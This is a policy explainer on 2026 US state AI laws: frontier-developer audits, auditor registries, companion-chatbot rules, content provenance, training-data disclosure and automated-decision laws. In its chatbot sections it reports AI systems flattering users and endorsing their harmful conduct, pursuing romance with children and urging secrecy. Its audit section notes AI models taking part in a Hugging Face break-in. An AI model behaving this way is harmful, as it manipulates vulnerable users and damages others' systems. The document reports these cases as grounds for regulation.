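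2. **Did it run the test?** Logs show a test on March 3, but training records show that engineers trained the model further on March 6. The company never tested the final version.
3. **Did it record the result accurately?** The model scored 56 percent. The auditor compares the raw scores with the summary in the transparency report.
4. **Did it act on the result?** Minutes show that the committee approved the safeguards on March 9, and engineering records show that they were working at launch.

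The company kept most of its promise but tested the wrong version. The auditor must decide whether that deviation is material, a term the act does not define. It probably would be if the extra training taught the model more biology, but it might not be if the training only changed the model's tone. The auditor would also want to know how the launch went ahead without anyone noticing, and might recommend a system that blocks the release of any version without a test result.

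The auditor would not have to judge whether the questions were hard enough or whether half was a sensible threshold. If the framework said only that the company "may" test, the auditor would have no deviation to find, so audits give companies another reason to avoid specific commitments.

An audit could still help with ambiguous wording, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor would have had to decide what the rule meant, and could have read internal documents that the Midas Project never saw.

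### What the public and the state receive

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as for its other safety documents. The next year's auditor could check whether the redactions were justified, because the audit covers the section that contains the redaction rules.

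DLA Piper notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them. The attorney general could presumably demand one during an investigation. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward.

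A company that fails to get an audit faces the same fines as for other violations of the act. It doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and an unfavorable report is not in itself a violation. But a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, and an auditor's finding that it did so would give the attorney general evidence.

### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. California's new requirements apply to auditors, although Fox-Sowell (2026) calls them "new audit requirements" in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. Under SB 813, developers don't have to undergo an audit to operate in California (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess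 Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 doesn't require developers to have audits either.

SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organization, which the state recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply for this recognition, what criteria they must meet and when they can lose it. Applicants will have to explain their benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and are free of control by the companies they assess. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

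Under an earlier version of the bill, a seven-member commission would have written two sets of safety standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for companies that wanted to show they had gone further. Legislators removed the commission and its standards in late August, a few days before the final vote.

AB 1405, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry for AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The 2025 version covered only audits that a state statute required, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. The final definition has no such limit, so if OpenAI voluntarily hired a firm in 2029 to check its compliance with SB 53, the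 firm would have to register. A laboratory that tested only whether a model could help build a weapon probably would not have to register, because it would be assessing the model rather than the company's controls.

AB 1405 requires auditors to describe their services, qualifications and procedures when they register, but it doesn't require the state to test their competence first. Their reports to clients must disclose any material gaps in the evidence they saw. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's standards, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

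### Whether enough auditors exist

In a letter opposing AB 1405, four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for such complex work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought these gaps might explain why no AI audit requirement had yet become law in California. Legislators had already cut audit clauses from SB 53 and from SB 243, the 2025 chatbot law. The committee's chair wrote AB 1405, so the committee had an interest in pointing to a problem the bill would solve, but the business groups opposing the bill had described the same problem.

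Companies resist audits because there are few auditors, and firms have little reason to train auditors while nobody has to hire them. Illinois tried to create demand first by requiring audits, and gave auditors almost 18 months to prepare. California has begun with supply, through criteria for verification organizations and a registry. The criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit requirement takes effect, and the registry may open a year later, so the first Illinois audits will probably go ahead without either.

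Industry groups objected to both approaches. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the trade groups that opposed the Illinois audit, also signed the letter against AB 1405. In an August 14 statement, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) complained that California, through SB 813 and AB 1405, was regulating auditors before deciding who needed them. The alliance wants states to build on international standards, but it does not say when those standards would be ready for audits of frontier developers.

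Eleven days later, in a letter to McNerney, BSA (2026) made the stronger criticism that a state designation could make a weak auditor look credible, because SB 813 doesn't require minimum experience, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods. The agency can still add such requirements to its criteria, and the value of the designation will depend largely on whether it does.

BSA also recommends that companies assess and manage their own risks, for example through impact assessments. That may be a real alternative to independent audits for a business that uses AI to screen job applicants. But the state laws already require frontier developers to write about their own risk management, and the main thing missing from them is an outside check on it.

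The shortage of experts is a smaller problem for the Illinois audit than for the testing that Massachusetts senators want. Accounting firms already check whether companies run, record and act on required procedures, and they can hire specialists to interpret a biology test. Judging whether a model is dangerous takes much rarer skills. However, the public will learn less about the models from the Illinois audit reports than from the testing.

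OpenAI's support for audits weakens the claim that they are unworkable. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed both California bills and said the company also supported audits in Massachusetts. BSA, of which OpenAI is a member, had opposed SB 813 two weeks earlier. But OpenAI announced its support only on the day Newsom signed the bills, so the announcement can't have done much to help them pass. A company may also support an audit it expects to pass.

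California's voluntary system could itself create some demand for audits. Under SB 813, if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. BSA warned that companies might feel they had to buy audits as a legal defense. Under the law, failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself, but a plaintiff could still ask why the company never had an audit.

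### When the client pays

The developer chooses the Illinois auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. With so few large frontier developers, losing one client could cost an auditor much of its business in this field. The three laws deal with conflicts of interest differently:

| | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | The required yearly audit | Auditors that want the state's designation | Covered audits from 2029 |
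| Financial ties | Neither side may have an interest in the other | State must consider how the auditor manages conflicts | No ties that would reasonably impair independence |
| Fee that depends on the results | Banned | Banned | Not mentioned, but reasonable pay is allowed |
| Auditing one's own work | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Jobs with the client | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No job talks during the audit; 12-month wait for staff who recently did the client's work under review |

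An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can start discussing a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

Investigations can be so expensive that an outside investigator depends on the company's help, even if the company pays it no fee. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the access for free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Few outsiders could afford such an investigation without the company's help, though the free access doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings.

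In its proposal, Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from government money or a pooled fund so that they don't depend on any one developer. None of the three laws does this. Illinois legislators could add the cost of audits to the oversight fees the state will charge large developers, and let the state choose the auditors.

### Secrets and conflicting state rules

Auditors may see unpublished details of weapons-related tests of models and of how a company protects its models. In Illinois, companies can require auditors to read documents on site, and can restrict their notes and forbid copies. Auditors' working papers that reach the state are exempt from public records requests. These rules reduce the risk of leaks, but they also make an auditor's work harder to check afterward.

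They could also conflict with California's AB 1405, which requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. If a firm checked a company's compliance with both states' laws in a single audit, the client could forbid it to keep copies that California requires.

TechNet, a technology trade group, warned of such fragmentation and pointed to an Ohio proposal and a Connecticut pilot program. Virginia is also studying the idea. For now the burden on frontier developers is small, because only Illinois requires them to be audited. SB 813 directs the agency to follow existing professional standards and avoid duplicate work "to the extent practicable", which BSA considers too weak.

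OpenAI would prefer that Congress require the assessments and set uniform rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. A draft federal bill would do so. SB 315's audit requirement could make it more likely than the California and New York laws to face a federal challenge, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies.

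## Laws on chatbots, AI-made content and training data

Few people will read a safety framework or an audit report. Most are more likely to encounter state AI laws through reminders that a chatbot is not a person or website labels on AI-generated pictures.

### The first chatbot laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. It defines these as systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold as friends or partners. Customer service bots, simple voice assistants and some video game characters are exempt.

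The company that offers the chatbot, called the operator, must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. The operator can't let anyone talk to the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line.

Operators have further duties to users they know are under 18. They must tell these users that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions. An operator that doesn't know its users' ages has few duties to minors beyond giving a general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some of them.

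New York's 2025 companion chatbot law requires a reminder every three hours to all users, including adults, that they are talking to a machine, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). It also requires a protocol for self-harm.

### What other states added in 2026

The 14 chatbot laws that states enacted in the first half of 2026 mostly build on these two. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) found that 12 state laws, including California's and New York's, share a basic structure, with a few rules for all users and extra protections for minors. These protections typically restrict sexual content, manipulation and some human-like behavior.

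The laws differ most in which products they cover. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any conversational AI service that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation. That could include products people don't use for companionship, such as a language tutor. Georgia's law also covers chatbots built into other platforms, according to Engine, which represents start-ups.

States also differ on how often a chatbot must remind people that it is not human. MultiState lists five states, including Colorado and Iowa, that require a reminder every three hours for everyone. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one every three hours for minors only, while Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The crisis protocol also covers threats to other people in Connecticut and Rhode Island, and eating disorders in Georgia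 and Washington.

Democratic-controlled Washington and Republican-controlled Georgia have passed similar chatbot laws. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, list the same reminders for both states, although MultiState lists Georgia's at three hours for all users. Georgia's law includes nine of the tracker's kinds of provision, compared with six in Washington's HB 2225. But Washington lets injured users sue, and courts there can increase their damages by up to $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

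Strict age checks are more common in Republican-backed bills, but Democratic-led Colorado also requires operators to estimate users' ages. In many other states, protections for minors apply only once an operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Some states apply their restrictions to all users, so operators don't need to determine who is a minor. Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed a Republican's chatbot bill in June.

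Engine reports that Tennessee went much further and made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. This is uncertain because neither MultiState nor Gluck and Fryc list Tennessee among the states with new chatbot laws, and Engine says that another Tennessee law from the same session only commissions a study of chatbot regulation.

### California's second chatbot law

In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. He said it might amount to a total ban for minors and promised to work on a replacement. He signed that replacement, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that the bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California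 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much more detailed ones.

| | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules for minors apply | When the operator knows that a user is a minor | Operator must determine every user's age or protect all users as if they were children |
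| Reminders for minors | Every three hours | "Periodically" in long conversations |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes them |
| Memory of earlier conversations | No rule | Off, unless a parent changes the setting |
| Behavior toward minors that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent | Sexual images and suggestions | Also romantic interest, claims to have emotions, excessive flattery and encouraging emotional reliance |
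| Outside audits | None | By January 2029, then every two years; smaller operators exempt until 2032 |
| Damages in private suits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages only |

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows child users must assess how it could harm them and take steps to reduce those risks. The operator must also publish a child safety policy that describes its safeguards. The audit requirement creates work for the auditors that California will register under AB 1405. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an audit until 2032.

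The law gives operators more discretion over alerting parents than its supporters suggest. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it need only notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If it alerts the parent, it must tell the child, and it shouldn't send the alert if that could put the child at risk of serious harm. If the operator knows that the conversations resulted in death or serious self-harm, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years and, if practicable, notify a parent.

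The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 appears to leave a six-month gap in California's protections for children who use companion chatbots. SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027 and deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, but most of the replacements don't apply until July 1. Until then, California would have no specific rule requiring break reminders for children or measures against sexual content from companion chatbots. The requirements for a general notice and a self-harm protocol remain in force.

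A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 200 children could cost up to $1 million, which is also the maximum penalty for a frontier developer's violation of SB 53. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million.

Families can also sue under SB 1119, but only if a child suffered actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. SB 1119 is newer and stricter than SB 243, but unlike SB 243 it has no minimum award, so a family with a small claim may find it harder to get a lawyer.

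### The case for SB 1119 and the objections

Supporters point to several deaths and to a December 2025 letter from 42 attorneys general. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the letter described parents' reports of chatbots that pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to keep secrets. According to figures the committee cites, about half of teenagers have used companion chatbots and 11 percent use them daily. Many of the cases it lists are allegations from lawsuits, and they don't show how often chatbots cause harm.

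A better argument for regulation is that companies may lose users by making their chatbots less flattering. In a 2026 *Science* paper that the committee quotes, Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people did. Even one conversation with a flattering system made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Users still trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to use them again.

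Some companies had already acted under pressure from lawsuits. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, and OpenAI said parents would be able to link their accounts to their children's and receive alerts. SB 1119 requires similar protections from companies that haven't adopted them. OpenAI had also worked with the advocacy group Common Sense Media on a ballot measure with many of the same elements, but the two later put it on hold.

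The privacy objection is that an operator can't identify children without checking adults as well. For apps, the check should reveal little, because a phone's operating system will pass on only an age range. But that signal may not be available in a web browser. Eichen and Leong explain that the attorney general's proposed rules would then require more than asking users their age. Operators could use facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

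An operator could avoid these checks by treating everyone as a child. Adults would then face a two-hour daily limit unless the operator actually knew they weren't children. How much privacy users lose will depend largely on how many companies offer the cryptographic methods, which avoid collecting a face scan or a copy of a passport.

TechNet objected that the time limits suit some products but not others. The law covers general-purpose assistants, so a 17-year-old using one for homework could lose access after an hour. A parent can change the limit, but it stays in place for teenagers whose parents never link an account.

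Opponents also objected on free speech grounds. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that the bill's original ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers was too vague to follow and invited censorship. Legislators replaced it with a duty to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The new wording describes the conduct more directly, but companies and courts could still disagree about what praise is disproportionate.

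The committee's staff replied that a chatbot has no free speech rights of its own, and that its answers may be too loosely connected to any person's message to count as that person's speech. They cited a Florida judge who refused to dismiss a wrongful death case against Character.AI despite the company's free speech defense. The case settled before a higher court could rule on it. The staff's argument is also mainly about the speaker's rights, but users have their own right to receive information, and age checks could discourage adults from using a lawful service.

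### Whether notices change behavior

TechNet complained that legislators were adding to SB 243 before anyone had evidence of whether it worked. The evidence on notices, such as a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't a person, is thin and gives little reason to expect much from them. Fraser and colleagues, whose 2026 paper the committee quotes, write that users of companion chatbots often already know they aren't talking to a person and still find the conversations emotionally meaningful.

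Minnesota's attorney general reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 report, writing that chatbots' design makes them seem misleadingly human despite reminders in the product, and that even trained engineers have confused them with people. Neither source compares people who received reminders with similar people who didn't, so reminders could still help some users, such as young children. But both suggest that rules on chatbots' behavior, such as SB 1119's rules on romance and emotional reliance, are likely to matter more than disclosure rules.

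SB 243 may produce better data. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. The reports will not include what happened to those users afterward, so they will not show whether the referrals prevented harm.

Whether warnings work could also come up in court, because a required notice forces a company to speak. The trade group NetChoice is challenging a New York law that requires mental health warnings on social media. It argues that the warnings make companies "speak the state's preferred message", according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A court has blocked a similar Colorado law. Notices that a chatbot is AI should be easier to defend, since they state a fact that nobody seriously disputes.

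### Marking AI-made content

States use two methods to help people recognize AI-made images, video and audio. A visible label is text or a symbol that viewers can see without special tools, but someone can crop it out. Provenance data is embedded in the file and records where the content came from and whether AI made or changed it. It can carry more detail than a label, but people need software to read it. Some systems also use a watermark, a hidden pattern in the image or sound itself.

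California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026 and relies heavily on provenance data.

1. **Creation.** Someone makes a fake photograph of a flood with a popular image generator. The file carries provenance data, which Senator Josh Becker's office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* describes as "tamper-evident". If the generator has more than a million monthly users, its maker must also offer a free tool that lets people check whether that system made or altered an image, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*.
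2. **Posting.** The person uploads the image to a large social network. From January 2027, the network must look for the data, show users whether AI made or altered the image, and let them inspect the details, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*.
3. **Downloading.** Another user saves the image and shares it elsewhere. An April version of AB 2713, described in the California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), would have barred large platforms from knowingly stripping the data from downloads. It would also have let them offer the data as a separate download.

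Newsom signed changes to the California AI Transparency Act on September 30. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says the changes prohibit deleting a digital watermark, allow access to metadata and strengthen the act to keep up with the technology. These descriptions seem to match AB 2713 and SB 1000, which Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) listed as pending in August. One version of SB 1000 would have removed the threshold for generators, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. That version's findings stated that provenance technology "is still developing".

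The marking can still be missing or get lost at every stage. The person who made the flood photograph might use a program that adds no provenance data. A screenshot creates a new file without the embedded data, although a watermark might survive. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the data with software before uploading the image, and a ban on deletion will do little to stop someone nobody can identify. A smaller website may not check for the data.

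A missing label therefore doesn't prove that a photograph is real. If people come to expect labels on AI-made images, they may trust unlabeled fakes more than before. Two later duties should reduce this problem. From 2027, websites that host AI generators may not distribute systems that fail to comply, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must embed provenance data by default, which would give photographers a way to show that their pictures are authentic.

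The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A large platform that ignored its duties for a month would owe about $150,000, which is small for a company of that size. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue.

Other states have started to follow. Engine lists Washington, Arizona, Illinois and New York among the states that advanced bills in 2026 to require provenance data on AI-made content. According to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), 13 states enacted or updated AI laws in the spring, and content provenance was among the subjects. Images posted online cross state lines, so differences in technical format could cause more trouble than differences in chatbot reminders. A platform can change a reminder for users in one state, but it can read provenance data only if the generator wrote it in a format the platform recognizes.

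### Disclosing training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level information about their training data, such as where it came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. This could help an author find out whether a company trained on books, but a general summary will rarely show whether it used a particular book.

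A major developer challenged California's AB 2013, and a federal court declined to block the law, according to Engine. California can enforce it while the case continues, but the ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. New York legislators have been considering a nearly identical bill.

Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to create and maintain databases of the copyrighted works in their training data. Such a database would be far more useful to authors than a summary. Engine argues that start-ups could not afford to build one and that training data is too large and varied for it to be technically feasible. Engine represents companies that would have to pay for the work, but the practical difficulty is real, since a developer that collects billions of web pages often can't tell who owns the text on them.

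## Laws on automated decisions about people

AI also affects people who never use it, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software ranks near the bottom. Colorado passed the country's broadest law on automated decisions about people in 2024, but replaced it in 2026 before it had taken effect. The new version mostly gives people notices and a chance to object. Other states have passed narrower rules for employers and health insurers.

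### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which is one that significantly affects someone's access to education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. A factor was substantial if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome, so the act also covered software that only advised a human.

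The act mainly required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Its definition of discrimination covered unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so a company could violate the act without meaning to discriminate. If hiring software recommended 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the gap would not automatically be illegal, since the software might measure something the job requires. But the employer would have had to look for such risks and deal with them.

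The act required a deployer to have a risk management program and to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data and performance, any risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it. A deployer that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Deployers that met all these requirements gained a legal presumption that they had used reasonable care.

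People's rights included notice before the decision, an explanation if it went against them, and an appeal. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the program and the assessments, but still had to provide the notices and the appeal.

### The delay and the replacement

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. He objected in particular that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent.

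In August 2025, Colorado legislators moved the 2024 act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Governor Polis then convened a work group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, technology companies and venture capitalists. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a review based on a tracker of state AI bills, reports that the group unanimously backed a replacement in March 2026. Legislators introduced it as SB 26-189 on May 1. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed the bill on May 14. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court had temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 act by then.

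According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the replacement left out the duty of reasonable care, risk management programs, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures. Legislators also dropped the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general and removed legal services from the covered decisions.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps the notices, the right to correct personal data and the right to human review. Developers must still tell deployers what a system is for and what its known limits are, and both developers and deployers must keep records for three years. These duties take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply to software that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

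### One rejected applicant under both laws

Dana, a hypothetical applicant, wants a job as a warehouse supervisor in Denver. The employer's software scores her 41 out of 100, partly because it wrongly recorded a two-year gap in her employment. A recruiter looks at the score and rejects her.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | A notice to Dana herself, with the system's purpose and a plain description of it | A notice that the employer uses such software, which can be a prominent public posting or link |
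| After the rejection | The principal reasons, how and how much the AI contributed, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; details of the system and data on request |
| Wrong data | A chance to correct it | Instructions for correcting it, but no right to correct scores or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
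| Employer's own checks for discrimination | An impact assessment and a review every year | None required |

The 2026 act does not expressly entitle Dana to the reasons for her rejection. The attorney general must write rules on what the notices contain, and a first draft from August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would again require reasons. An employer could not just cite its internal standards. In the notice, it would have to tell Dana her score, that a recruiter had reviewed it, and that the employment gap was a main reason for her rejection, which would allow her to spot the mistake.

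Dana could have the gap corrected, but not the score, so she would also need to ask for human review. The new act has stricter requirements for this review than the old one. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, look at the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". But an employer that rejects 5,000 people for one job may well argue that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable, and the job may be filled before Dana gets her review.

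Under the August draft, an employer would also be in violation if it could not explain how the software had influenced the decision. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, concludes that employers could not use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the main reasons for each result. This requirement could change hiring more than the notices, because it would affect which products employers can buy.

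The 2024 act gave employers a reason to compare the software's recommendations across groups every year, and the 2026 act doesn't. This is Dana's biggest loss, though she would never have seen the comparison. If the software recommends 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, each of the 70 rejected women could receive an accurate notice, but none of the notices would reveal the gap, because finding it requires comparing the groups.

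Dana could still sue for discrimination under Colorado's existing civil rights law, and the new act makes clear that using software is no defense. It also divides fault between the developer and the employer, and generally voids contracts in which one agrees to cover liability for the other's discrimination. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is a fair description of how the law handles lawsuits, but Colorado did retreat on prevention, because a lawsuit comes only after the harm and only if somebody suspects discrimination.

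Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, as under the 2024 act. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the first fiscal year, legislators gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the new law and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time position.

### The dispute over Colorado's rules

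The attorney general published a revised draft on October 6, 2026, and must adopt final rules by January 1. The draft presumes that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and decided the same way. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who saw the software's output but reached the same conclusion independently, by studying an applicant's résumé, would still trigger the presumption.

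He has a point, but an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Dana has no way to prove what the recruiter was thinking. If she had to prove it, almost any employer with a human in the process could say the human had decided.

The Chamber also wants the first duties to take effect at least twelve months after the rules are final, and complains that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance. It says employers should be able to name categories of data sources, such as public records, instead of every database and data broker. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, technology and banking groups raised similar concerns about timing and conflicts with existing laws. The complaint about timing is hard to dismiss, since companies may see the final text only days before they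 have to follow it.

In joint comments, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step but said it would still let companies evade responsibility for harm.

### Texas and California

Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, bans building or using AI in order to discriminate unlawfully, to encourage self-harm or crime, or for a few other purposes. A difference in results between groups does not prove intent to discriminate on its own, so the gap between men and women in the hiring example would not by itself violate the law. HB 149 also would not require a private employer in Texas to notify Dana.

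Under HB 149, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. This period is poorly suited to a ban on deliberate conduct, because even an employer that set out to discriminate gets two months to stop. Such an employer could still face claims under older civil rights laws. Like the approach Polis said he preferred in 2024, HB 149 focuses on intent, but it does little about unintentional bias.

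Businesses must comply with California's regulations on automated decisions, issued under its privacy law, from January 1, 2027, the same day Colorado's act takes effect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only software that substantially replaces human judgment. For example, the rules would not apply to software that scores job applicants if the recruiter understood the score, weighed other information and had the power to overrule it.

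If they did apply, Dana would get a much fuller notice in advance, and the employer would generally have to let her opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person. Some hiring tools are exempt if they only assess ability and work without unlawful discrimination. Colorado's act gives people weaker rights than California's rules do, but it protects more people because it covers more software and more employers, including small firms and nonprofits.

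### Narrower rules for employers and health insurers

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed a law that prohibits employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss a worker. According to the governor, a second new law requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff.

Connecticut has required a similar disclosure since October 1, 2026. When employers give the advance notice of mass layoffs that federal law requires, they must say whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). These disclosures could help officials track how many jobs AI displaces, but they don't give workers grounds to contest a dismissal.

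Republican-led states such as Iowa and Democratic-led states such as Washington have restricted health insurers' use of AI. Babwah Brennen counts at least six such new laws in the first half of 2026. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) finds that the 2026 health care laws focused on prior authorization, an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Several states prohibit insurers from denying coverage based on AI alone. In these states, a person must review the case, and the insurer must keep enough documentation to support an appeal.

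If software flags a scan as unnecessary, the insurer can't deny it on that basis alone. But the protection this gives patients depends on how carefully the reviewer examines each case. A reviewer who handles 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each and will probably accept most of the software's recommendations. California's rule on dismissals has the same weakness if a manager can satisfy it by approving a list of dismissals. Colorado's requirement that reviewers look at the evidence and not default to the software is a better model, though an outsider would struggle to check whether they do.

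### Why the broad duty lost and narrow rules spread

Despite the near collapse of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Epstein Becker Green sees employment law moving toward audits and duties to show that AI systems don't discriminate. But one of its main examples, Colorado's SB 26-189, dropped the duties that best fit that description.

Businesses argued that the 2024 act would be expensive and would drive technology companies out of Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. No one can check either prediction now. The act stood out for the number of organizations it would have affected. SB 53 binds a handful of AI developers, several of which had already published safety plans. Colorado's act applied to employers, banks, landlords, hospitals and schools, many of which had never assessed their software for bias. The "reasonable care" standard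 is also open-ended, so a company could not be certain in advance that it had done enough, even with the presumption in its favor.

Polis shared some of these concerns. According to CAID, he also considered a bill against rent-setting software too broad and likely to create legal uncertainty for legitimate businesses, and he vetoed it in 2025. He had asked for changes to the 2024 act since the day he signed it, so he was never likely to defend it. The work group had finished its draft before xAI sued over the act in April, so the lawsuit can't explain the replacement, though it may have hurried legislators.

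Supporters of Colorado's 2024 act had little evidence to offer in reply, because legislators replaced it before anyone had used the rights it created. When the act passed, Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* called it a step in the right direction that would need aggressive enforcement, and said its success would be judged years later. Consumer groups in Polis's work group backed the new version, which suggests they saw some value in it or feared getting nothing.

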